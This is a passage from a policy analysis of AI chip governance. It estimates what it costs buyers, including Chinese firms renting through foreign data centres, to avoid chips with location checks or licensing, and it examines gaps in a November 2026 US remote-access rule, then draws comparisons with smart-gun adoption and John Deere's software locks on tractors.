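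OpenAI has been more welcoming of domestic rules than Anthropic. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described it as the most supportive company in Senate talks on an AI bill. Anthropic's draft bill would also use independent evaluators but would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

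Both companies took these positions before the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft appeared in December. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills focus on evaluating models rather than metering chips, so Congress has not yet made developers take a position on metering.

If it did, most frontier developers would probably keep their Nvidia chips and lobby over the details. They would gain most from a high threshold, a narrow group of auditors and an exemption for chips they design themselves. That exemption would let a developer move its most sensitive training to ungoverned chips without breaking the law.

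## Renting computing power abroad and other ways to avoid a governed chip

Few buyers can design their own chips. The rest can buy smuggled chips, rent computing power, switch to another supplier, or make do with older, Chinese or consumer hardware. A buyer's exit cost is the cost of the cheapest alternative that meets its needs.

### How to price an alternative

The job determines which alternatives are worth pricing. A hospital that wants to run a small model can use almost any modern chip, while a developer training a very large one needs thousands of fast chips in one connected cluster. For each alternative that can do the work,

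*exit cost* = (cost of the work on the alternative − cost on governed chips) + cost of switching + cost of delay + expected legal losses

Suppose the German insurer from the earlier example needs its 1,000 chips for three years. A governed chip costs $40,000, plus a hypothetical $10,000 for power, space and staff, or $50,000 in all. Renting an ungoverned chip at $2 an hour costs $2 × 24 × 365 × 3 = $52,560. The exit cost is then $2,560 a chip instead of the $9,000 assumed earlier. If the insurer could resell its governed chips for $8,000 each after three years, the exit cost rises to $10,560. Both figures are well above the insurer's aversion of $300, so it still buys governed chips.

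If the insurer needed the chips for only 90 days, it would rent them anyway, for $4,320 each. Its exit cost would be the extra amount, if any, that an ungoverned provider charged.

Renting doesn't help the Malaysian trading company, because it can't resell a chip it doesn't own. But its customers in China want computing power, which they can rent.

### Why location checks miss renters

Location verification doesn't show who is using a chip over the internet, so a company in Shenzhen that rents governed GPUs in Johor Bahru doesn't need to look for ungoverned ones.

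The other features affect tenants more. If a chip's licence lapsed, the tenant's work would stop, although the tenant could move it to another provider. A meter would record the work, but a regulator would also need the provider's customer records to identify the tenant.

Renting can also be much cheaper than buying on the black market. At the late-November rate of $7.19 an hour for each B300, renting an eight-chip server costs about $504,000 a year. A Chinese company could rent one for more than two years with the $1.1 million that dealers in China were asking in June, or for about six years with the $3 million black-market price in November. The renter also gets maintenance, which Nvidia won't provide for a smuggled server.

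### Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips

Until November 2026, this kind of renting was legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export rules did not apply to computing power supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Buying chips for use abroad was harder. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, but kept a presumption against selling them to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

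The best-documented rental is in Norway. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained access to the chips there through the British neocloud Nscale. The formal customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Nvidia limits how much capacity a neocloud may rent to Chinese firms, not how much revenue it may earn from them.

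Nscale has since made leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Renting that many chips at the November B300 rate would cost about $380 million a year, though large tenants on long leases usually pay less.

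Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, also filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had been Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Location checks would not have flagged the rentals, whatever investigators find about the missing chips.

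A less clear case alarmed Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a few days later BIS began to list the countries where Chinese firms rented chips, separately from those with black markets. Remote use of a chip in Thailand was legal at the time, so the accusation of illegality depends on how the chips got there.

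### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it.

Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to some data centres. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, in Norway as much as in Malaysia. BIS decides applications case by case.

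The licence is for the chips, not the rental contract, so BIS can restrict renting without abandoning its view that cloud computing is not an export. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving these customers after receiving its chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

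A court might reject this approach. Stanciuc reported in August that BIS's powers were designed for physical goods and might not cover cloud deals, and that the House had passed a bill to grant that authority. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with clients in the industry, calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals "contestable". The remote-access licensing regime reported to be in December's defence bill would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis.

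Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has all the chips it wants.

A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian neocloud. Honest tenants in the region may rent from American companies even if they would have preferred a local one.

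How strictly BIS will enforce the rule is uncertain. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted it. Evaders could reasonably take a rule less seriously if the agency enforcing it didn't want it. But under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter export controls, so their governments have a reason to police renting themselves.

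### The threshold in chips

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

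The figure of 15,824 agrees with official practice. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or about 15,800 TPP each.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough to exceed it. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway come to 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Even if each of Tencent's 6,000 GB300s counted for no more than a B200, together they would come to 18 times the threshold.

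The threshold is low by the standards of export control. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a single customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, as a low-risk amount, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Still, 758 H100s running at 40% of full speed for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be $13.3 million.

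The threshold also applies to the total across linked data centres, which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. A provider that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta needs a licence only if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate from the rest.

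### What the rule leaves open

The most obvious gap is small rentals. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, which might not know about the others. The rule adds up computing power within a data centre or a linked group, but doesn't appear to do so across a tenant's separate contracts. ByteDance would need at least seven unlinked sites to replace its chips in Norway this way.

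Splitting the chips across separate sites makes a large training run harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly, and joining the sites closely enough to train one model could make them count as linked data centres. Separate sites are better suited to running finished models, generating training data and doing smaller experiments. The rule therefore hinders buyers who want to avoid governed chips for a large training run much more than those who want to avoid them for a small project.

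The rule doesn't make clear how the threshold applies when several Chinese companies use one data centre. Its summary refers to computing power for "companies", while its detailed explanation refers to "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, ten companies could each rent 700 H100s at a single site without anyone needing a licence.

Hidden ownership is a harder problem. Spring is a Singapore company, but its ultimate parent is Chinese, so the new rule covers it. A provider has to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers, and US export law treats a provider that deliberately ignores warning signs as if it knew. An evader could set up a company in a local associate's name, with no Chinese shareholder on record, or rent through a reseller. The rule also covers indirect access, but the provider may see only the reseller's name.

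Tenants can also misdescribe their work. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. ByteDance and Tencent need such systems, but they could also use the same GPUs to train a language model. Location verification couldn't detect the switch, though workload metering might if it recorded enough about the traffic between chips.

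Some hardware falls outside the rule. A data centre in Malaysia that used only Chinese chips, or cards too slow to count as advanced, could serve any customer. Putting covered chips into foreign equipment doesn't avoid the rule, which applies however small the American share of the equipment is. US controls also reach many chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

Data centres in the United States may be another gap. The rule's explanation refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that never leaves the United States seems not to trigger it. Neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement covers chips in these data centres, so a foreign tenant could find large numbers of ungoverned chips to rent there.

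Early price movements suggest that the rule is having an effect. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that rents for B300s fell in Asia within a week, and quotes the head of Liquid Compute describing data centres there as "trying to broker it into the US". Rents inside China rose by about 10% over roughly the same period, as one would expect if Chinese tenants were losing access to chips abroad and competing for those at home, though a few weeks of prices are weak evidence. If the gap between the two markets lasts, it will directly measure how much the rule has added to the exit cost.

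### Other American chips, older chips, Chinese chips and consumer cards

A neocloud that objects to Fleet Intelligence can instead buy from AMD, another American company, whose chips aren't subject to Nvidia's requirement. The main difficulty in switching is adapting software written for Nvidia's chips. This option would lose most of its appeal if Congress required location verification on all advanced chips, including AMD's.

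A buyer who switches to older Nvidia chips needs no new software. Nvidia has shipped millions of Hopper GPUs, so a buyer who wants a few hundred second-hand ones can probably find them. But older chips are less efficient. It takes about seven A100s, a model from 2020, to match the 16-bit arithmetic of one B300, and together they use about twice the power. At the recent Chinese price of up to $82,000 for a server of eight, seven A100s cost up to about $72,000, compared with about $137,500 for one B300 at June's price in China. The cost of switching to older chips is modest for a buyer with cheap electricity and small models, but a developer that needs 100,000 B300s would have to find, house and connect 700,000 A100s.

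Chinese chips offer the most protection against an American shutdown, but they are slower. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would do 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of an H100. Suppose two Chinese chips, each costing $26,000 to buy and run for three years, replace one governed chip that costs $50,000. The hardware then costs $2,000 more. If adapting the software costs $10 million, that adds $10,000 per governed chip for a buyer replacing 1,000 of them, but $200 for a buyer replacing 50,000. Large buyers therefore have a lower exit cost per chip, if they can get enough Chinese chips.

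Supply is probably the main obstacle to switching to Chinese chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, more than that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Chinese companies have places to put chips, yet the largest still order huge quantities from Nvidia. Buyers outside China also face legal risk. In 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export controls.

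Consumer cards are easy to buy, and a small company can run or adapt modest models on them. But Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB, and lacks the fast direct links that data-centre GPUs use to exchange data. The licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers also forbids most use in data centres.

Workstation cards are a more serious substitute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards for $35 billion, or at most about $11,700 each, according to a Reuters report cited in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The size of the orders suggests that the cards can do useful work and that domestic chips aren't plentiful. But Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, so most of the demand will have to go elsewhere.

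### The alternatives compared

The rankings in the table are estimates based on the costs above and assume the buyer wants to avoid a feature on new Nvidia chips. "Listed" companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country that the November rule covers.

| Alternative | Likely exit cost | Main costs | Buyers most likely to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, for companies that are not listed | Close to zero for short jobs; about $2,600–10,600 a chip over three years in the example | Control of the hardware and its resale value | Banks, universities, start-ups, and developers hiding a run if the provider has no meter |
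| Renting up to 758 H100s at a site, for listed companies | Low | Splitting larger jobs between sites | Chinese start-ups and research institutes |
| Renting more than that, for listed companies | High without a licence | Legal risk, concealment and possible loss of service | Large Chinese developers |
| Chips from another American company | Moderate, and rising if Congress requires checks on all advanced chips | Adapting software | Neoclouds that object to Fleet Intelligence |
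| Older Nvidia chips | Low for small jobs, very high for frontier training | Power, space and limited supply | Universities and small laboratories, including military ones |
| Chinese chips | Moderate in China, high elsewhere | Speed, software, supply and US legal risk | Chinese public bodies, and governments that fear an American shutdown |
| Consumer and workstation cards | Low for small models, very high for large training runs | Memory, slow links and, for workstation cards in China, supply | Small companies, and Chinese firms running finished models |

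## Smart guns and the backlash against them

American gun buyers who disliked smart guns gave up nothing by refusing them, because shops still sold ordinary guns. Their resistance helped keep smart guns off the market for two decades. Chip buyers, by contrast, usually have to give something up to avoid chips with governance features.

A smart gun is a firearm that fires only for an authorised user, identified by fingerprint, face or a radio token such as a ring or watch. The best-known model is a pistol from the Colorado company Biofire, whose founder described it to a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025). No mechanical part connects the trigger to the firing pin. Sensors check the holder's fingerprint and face, and the electronics fire the gun only if an authorised user is holding it. The gun locks again as soon as it leaves the user's hand. The owner can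 authorise up to five people. The gun has no wireless connection.

### The Smith & Wesson boycott

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gunmaker, faced more than 30 lawsuits as cities sued the industry over gun violence. On 17 March it made a deal with the Clinton administration, and 15 cities agreed to drop their suits. The company promised to fit locks to its guns, hold its dealers to a code of conduct and spend 2% of its revenue developing smart guns within 36 months. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*, all the company's newly designed handguns would have the technology.

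The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and its sales fell by nearly 40% in a year, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account from the gun-control group Everytown. In May 2001 Smith & Wesson's British owner sold the company for $15 million, after paying more than $100 million for it in 1987. The Bush administration abandoned the agreement, which nobody had enforced.

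Customers boycotted Smith & Wesson to punish it for making the deal. The company had only a prototype smart gun, so the boycott doesn't show how much buyers disliked smart guns. Reason's *Gun Dealers* reported that many retailers and at least one major wholesaler would rather drop the brand than accept the deal's conditions on how they did business. The NRA said those conditions would apply to every gun in a shop, whoever made it.

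The boycott probably didn't cause all of Smith & Wesson's 40% drop in sales, because the whole market was also shrinking. One of Georgia's biggest gun shops told ABC News, in *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, that its sales were down by about 20%, and the report suggested that fewer people were buying guns for protection because crime was falling. One shop is a poor guide to a national trend, but if sales fell by 20% everywhere, Smith & Wesson's fell by only 25% relative to the market (0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75).

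Smith & Wesson's customers could easily buy from another gunmaker. Glock had briefly joined the negotiations and considered a similar deal, but it refused within days of the announcement, so Smith & Wesson faced the boycott alone.

### New Jersey's law and the Armatix iP1

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would have required every handgun sold by dealers in the state to be a smart gun, starting 30 months after smart guns went on sale anywhere in the United States, according to Morning Consult's *Smart Guns Have Been Under Development for Decades* (2022).

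The German company Armatix tried to enter the American market in 2014 with the iP1, a small-calibre pistol controlled by a radio watch. The Trace (2016) reported that a dealer in Rockville, Maryland, received death threats after he decided to sell it. As far as Maryland's handgun board knows, Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States.

The New Jersey law explains why people would care what a shop in Maryland sold. When a buyer weighs aversion against exit cost, the choice normally affects only that buyer, but here one purchase could have taken away everyone else's choice in New Jersey. Even people with nothing against the pistol therefore had a reason to stop others from buying it. Suppose that 100,000 people a year buy handguns in New Jersey and that each would pay $300 to keep ordinary ones on sale. The first smart gun sold would then threaten a loss of $30 million a year, far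 more than a dealer could make by selling it.

Some supporters of smart guns also wanted the law repealed and called it a "poison pill", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016). In January 2016, Governor Chris Christie refused to sign a replacement that would only have required dealers to offer at least one smart gun. The NRA had also opposed the replacement.

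Christie's successor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar measure in 2019. Under it, New Jersey dealers can keep selling ordinary guns but must also offer a smart gun from a state-approved list. A state commission adopted standards for the list in June 2023 but had yet to design the tests and the application process, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023).

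The duty to stock a smart gun starts only when one is on the list. Kloepfer testified in April 2025 that Biofire would not submit its pistol, because approval would force every gun shop in the state to carry it. He feared that this would burden the dealers whose goodwill Biofire needed and let politicians exploit the product politically. Even the milder law therefore gave a manufacturer a reason to avoid approval.

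### The market since Biofire's launch

Biofire unveiled its pistol in April 2023. Dawn reported in *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* that a prototype twice failed to fire at a launch demonstration, though a second one worked. The company shipped its first guns to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). By April 2025 it had taken thousands of deposits.

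The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) lists three smart guns on sale in the United States. Biofire's starts at $1,499. Lodestar's costs $995, uses a fingerprint, a PIN and Bluetooth, and needs charging every day unless the owner puts it in sleep mode. Free State Firearms' pistol starts at $1,895 and works with a radio ring. A Texas sheriff's office uses it when transporting prisoners. None of the three companies has disclosed its sales, and the board describes the market as very limited. No major gunmaker has announced plans for a smart gun.

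The board sees some evidence that New Jersey's original law held the technology back, since products appeared only after its repeal. Kloepfer says the law angered gun owners and scared off investors. But he founded Biofire in 2016, three years before the repeal, and needed years of engineering to produce a gun he could sell. Repeal may have made it easier to raise money, but the timing doesn't show that the law was the main obstacle.

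Repeal couldn't solve the problem of cost. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one, and the commission's *Final Report* (2025) repeats the figure.

### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of interest in smart guns range from 5% to 60%. Much of the public argument has been about two surveys. One is a national poll that the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade group, commissioned in October 2013 and reported in *America’s Love of Technology Meets Firearms in an Imperfect Union* (2013). In that poll, 14% of respondents said they were likely to buy a smart gun, and 74% doubted that it would be reliable.

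Julia Wolfson and colleagues published a much more favourable result in 2016. They surveyed 3,949 people online in January 2015, about half of them gun owners, according to Medical Xpress (2016). They asked how willing people would be to choose "a childproof gun that fires only for authorized users" if they were buying a new handgun. About 59% of all respondents were willing, compared with 43% of gun owners.

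A later Johns Hopkins study surveyed more than 1,500 gun owners. The Trace reported that 19% said they would be likely to pay $300 extra for a smart gun. Only 5% were very likely to buy one, according to NSSF (2019). By contrast, the polling company Premise (2023) found that 60% of gun owners were interested.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSSF, 2013 | US adults | Likelihood of buying a smart gun | 14% very or somewhat likely |
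| Wolfson and colleagues, 2015 survey | 3,949 US adults | Willingness to choose a "childproof" gun if buying a handgun | 59% of all respondents and 43% of gun owners willing |
| Johns Hopkins, published 2019 | More than 1,500 gun owners | Likelihood of buying a smart gun, and of paying $300 extra | 5% very likely to buy; 19% likely to pay the extra |
| Morning Consult, 2022 | US adults | Interest in using a smart gun | 43% interested |
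| Premise, 2023 | Gun owners | Interest in buying a biometric smart gun | 60% interested |

Wording accounts for much of the difference. The word "childproof" draws attention to a benefit few people would reject, whereas NSSF's pollsters told respondents that smart guns relied on batteries before asking about reliability. Wolfson's question also began with the assumption that the respondent was buying a handgun, so someone who never intends to own one could truthfully answer yes to it and no to NSSF's. Expressing interest in using a smart gun is an even weaker commitment.

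Many respondents had no firm opinion. In Morning Consult's survey, 56% of adults had heard nothing about smart guns, so their answers depended heavily on the description they had just read. A third of the gun owners in Wolfson's survey were undecided.

In Wolfson's survey, gun owners were less willing to buy a smart gun than the public as a whole, and people who owned several types of gun were the least willing, at 35.5%. If those owners also buy more guns than other people, the smart gun's share of sales would be lower than the share of people willing to buy one.

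The Johns Hopkins study also used too low a price. It acknowledged that smart guns would probably cost much more than its survey assumed, so the results would overstate their popularity. If an ordinary pistol costs $500, Biofire's costs about $1,000 more, over three times the $300 premium in the survey.

### Reliability, control and fear of a mandate

Doubts about reliability have the most direct evidence. In the Johns Hopkins study, about 70% of gun owners were very or somewhat concerned that a smart gun might not work. Cassandra Crifasi, a gun-policy researcher, told Marketplace (2019) that self-defence had replaced hunting as the main reason for owning a gun. Reliability matters more for self-defence than for hunting because an owner whose gun fails against an intruder could be killed.

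The police had similar doubts, although New Jersey's law posed little threat to their own weapons. The sheriff of King County, Washington, supported the idea of smart guns but said he would want them for his officers only if they worked "110 percent of the time". His caution suggests that reliability would have been a serious obstacle even without the political dispute.

Dislike of being controlled is harder to measure. The owner of a Biofire pistol decides who can fire it, and neither the company nor the government can monitor it or switch it off remotely. Yet critics called smart guns "a backdoor to controlling firearm ownership", according to Biometric Update's *US’ first biometric gun to reach buyers this month*. They seem to have worried mainly about what the government might do next, a concern that is hard to separate from fear of a mandate. An AI chip that needed a government licence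 would give an outsider real control, so the objection to being controlled could be stronger for chips than for guns.

The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2013), warned that smart guns could lead to a ban on all guns without the technology the government required. New Jersey's law already had that purpose. Many gun owners distinguish between selling smart guns and requiring them. In the Johns Hopkins study, 79% supported letting shops stock them alongside ordinary guns, while 70% of the adults in NSSF's poll opposed a mandate.

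In 2025, a Massachusetts state commission considered a sales-tax exemption for people who bought smart guns, and another for people who also traded in an ordinary gun. NSSF's representative and both members appointed by the legislature's minority leaders voted for the first and against the second. They were willing to subsidise smart guns, but not to reward people for giving up ordinary ones. Three votes are a small sample, but these voters faced an actual policy choice, not a hypothetical one in a poll.

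### What carries over to AI chips

A gun buyer's exit cost can be negative. With an ordinary pistol at $500 and Biofire's smart gun at $1,500, avoiding the smart gun saves $1,000, so the exit cost is −$1,000. A buyer willing to pay $600 extra for the smart feature has an aversion of −$600, which is still greater than the exit cost, so the buyer chooses the ordinary pistol. Low sales of smart guns therefore don't prove that buyers dislike them.

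Most buyers of Nvidia chips are in the opposite position. Fleet Intelligence is free, and avoiding governed chips cost $9,000 apiece in the earlier example, so a buyer could strongly dislike the feature and still accept it. The gun market is a better guide to how short-term renters of computing power might behave, since they can often change provider at almost no cost and could leave over even a mild objection.

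Many people refused smart guns, but most of them were lawful owners, and the case offers little evidence of whether criminals in particular avoided the feature. Ordinary guns stayed widely available, so criminals had no need to change what they bought or stole. A smart gun also doesn't stop its authorised user from committing a crime, as Kloepfer acknowledges. Someone who could buy a gun legally and planned to misuse it would have no special reason to avoid a smart gun. A location check on a chip, by contrast, can expose the buyer's own scheme.

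Selection could still weaken the safety benefit. According to The Trace, the gun owners most likely to buy a smart gun already stored their guns safely. Smart guns might go mainly to homes where they would prevent few accidents, even if no one tried to evade a rule. Voluntary location checks could likewise attract data centres that already keep careful records. But the gun study covered only existing owners, and Biofire also targets first-time buyers, who may have less safe habits.

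New Jersey's experience also suggests that lawmakers should be careful about tying a mandate to the success of a voluntary product. The Chip Security Act contains a weaker version of this link, because officials would study further mechanisms after introducing location checks and could later require those too. A foreign ministry that could tolerate location checks might oppose them for fear that licensing would follow. Chipmakers might also hesitate to demonstrate a working licence system if that would remove the best argument against requiring one.

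## Older tractors and the price of avoiding manufacturer software locks

A buyer who dislikes a new feature can sometimes buy a machine made before the feature existed. Some American farmers do this with tractors, and well-kept models from the 1980s and 1990s fetch high prices. Most of the evidence points to causes other than the one commonly given, which is that newer machines run on software only a dealer can fully service. Tractor auctions therefore don't directly measure what law-abiding buyers pay to keep control of their equipment.

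### How a software lock stops a repair

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued the tractor maker Deere & Company (John Deere) in January 2025. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Deere's software locks in detail. Deere settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026).

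In the late 1980s, Deere began installing controllers, small computers that each monitor and run particular functions. A large tractor can now have more than 20. When something goes wrong, a controller records a fault code, and some faults shut the machine down. A farmer may be able to read the code but may need Deere's software to find the cause and clear the code.

Replacing a part can be even harder. A new controller, and some of the sensors and valves that work with it, need a file from Deere's server before the repair is complete, a step known as parts pairing. A farmer who has correctly fitted the right part may therefore still have to wait for a dealer.

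In about 1999, Deere developed a program called Service ADVISOR that can do all these jobs, but it supplied the full version only to its dealers, who generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024. Since 2017, Deere has offered customers a weaker version that can't reprogram controllers. It most recently cost $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal, or $26,200 over ten years.

Farmers could hardly have predicted these costs when they bought a tractor. The complaint cites a review of fault codes on 14 families of Deere machines, which found 2,958 codes that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of those codes came with a message telling the owner to contact a dealer. The price of an unlocked tractor can reflect only the trouble that buyers expect from a locked one, which may be much less than the trouble they would actually have.

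### Record prices at auction

The Star Tribune's *For tech-weary Midwest farmers, 40-year-old tractors now a hot commodity* (2020) reported bidding wars over John Deere tractors from around 1980. Kris Folland, a Minnesota farmer, paid $18,000 for a 1979 model when a new tractor would have cost at least $150,000. He told the newspaper that older tractors were also much easier to fix.

Greg Peterson, who has tracked auction prices for 36 years as Machinery Pete, has since reported much higher prices. The table combines the Star Tribune's figures with sales from two of his AgWeb columns, *Truths About the Used Tractor Market* and *Machinery Pete*.

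| John Deere model | Built | Hours of use | Price | Place and date of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4640 | 1979 | 826 | $61,000 | Minnesota, August 2019 |
| 4440 | 1980 | 2,147 | $43,500 | Minnesota, April 2019 |
| 4755 | 1991 | 5,072 | $82,000 | Iowa |
| 4960 | 1993 | 3,637 | $139,360 | Kentucky |
| 8210 | 2000 | 3,692 | $133,250 | Nebraska, December 2025 |
| 8295R | 2009 | 1,091 | $230,000 | Iowa, December 2025 |

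Deere built the last two tractors after it introduced its dealer-only software. They may have fewer controllers than a current model, but a buyer determined to avoid the locks would have chosen an older tractor.

Record prices are also a poor guide to the whole market. In the month those two tractors sold, used tractors at auction sold for 2.5% less than a year earlier, according to farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication. The 4960 sold for only 22% more than the previous record, which had stood for nearly 11 years, so the record rose by less than 2% a year.

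### Condition, scarcity and the cost of a new tractor

Most of the record-setting tractors had done unusually little work. Tractors of the 4440's generation typically last 12,000 to 15,000 hours. Folland's 4440 had done 9,000 hours when he bought it, and he expected another 5,000 before a major repair, so he paid $3.60 for each remaining hour. If the 4440 in the table also lasts 14,000 hours, its buyer paid $43,500 for 11,853 hours, or $3.67 an hour. It cost more than twice as much as Folland's because it had more than twice as much life left. A new $150,000 tractor that lasts 14,000 hours costs $10.71 an hour, though it may be more powerful and comfortable.

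Old tractors were selling for record prices before software became the usual explanation. MPR News' *Old farm machinery harvesting high prices* (2013) described a John Deere 4450 that cost about $54,000 new in 1988 and sold for $70,750 in 2013. Consumer prices roughly doubled over that period, so the tractor still lost about a third of its value after inflation. The article attributed the high prices to high farm incomes, low interest rates, tax breaks and a shortage of used machines, and did not mention software.

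The price of new machines has probably become a bigger influence since then. Peterson points to increases of 15% to 25% in 2021, 2022 and 2023 that manufacturers never reversed. A tractor that rose by 15% in each of those years would cost 52% more by the end. Farmers who can't afford a new machine compete for good used ones of any age. The average auction price of the John Deere 8R 340 rose by 12.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to AgWeb's *Record-Breaking Auction Prices Signal Scarcity in Top-End Used Machinery*, although dislike of locks would have pushed down the price of a modern tractor so full of software.

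Nostalgia also affects prices. The man who bought a John Deere 4455 for a record $97,850 in Kentucky told Peterson he had come to buy it and have Peterson sign it. At the same auction he paid $154,500, another record, for a much newer 6150M, so he wasn't avoiding modern tractors. In *The Pricing and Depreciation Patterns of Used Tractors*, Daninger and Gunderson (2017) left out all models built before 1990 because collectors can distort the figures.

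Their study of auction sales also found that buyers pay more for some electronics. On a three-year-old, 250-horsepower John Deere with 1,000 hours of use, a guidance system added about $4,650 to a price of roughly $128,000. Folland had fitted satellite steering to his 1979 tractor. Farmers like him evidently don't mind computers but want to be able to repair the machine.

### Emissions equipment

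Dealers and auctioneers usually describe the tractors in demand as "pre-DEF, pre-Tier IV". Tier 4 is a US emissions standard that makers of farm machines phased in mainly between 2008 and 2015. To meet it, many engines inject diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), a urea solution, into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. This system adds a tank, a pump and sensors, all of which can fail.

The timing suggests that emissions equipment matters more to buyers than the locks. Deere had restricted its repair software to dealers since about 1999, but Peterson saw buyers begin to favour pre-DEF tractors between 2012 and 2016, as the new engines arrived, and the preference grew much stronger later. Emissions equipment and locks also make each other worse. A failed exhaust sensor is a nuisance if the farmer can replace it and restart the machine, but much more serious if a dealer has to come out during harvest.

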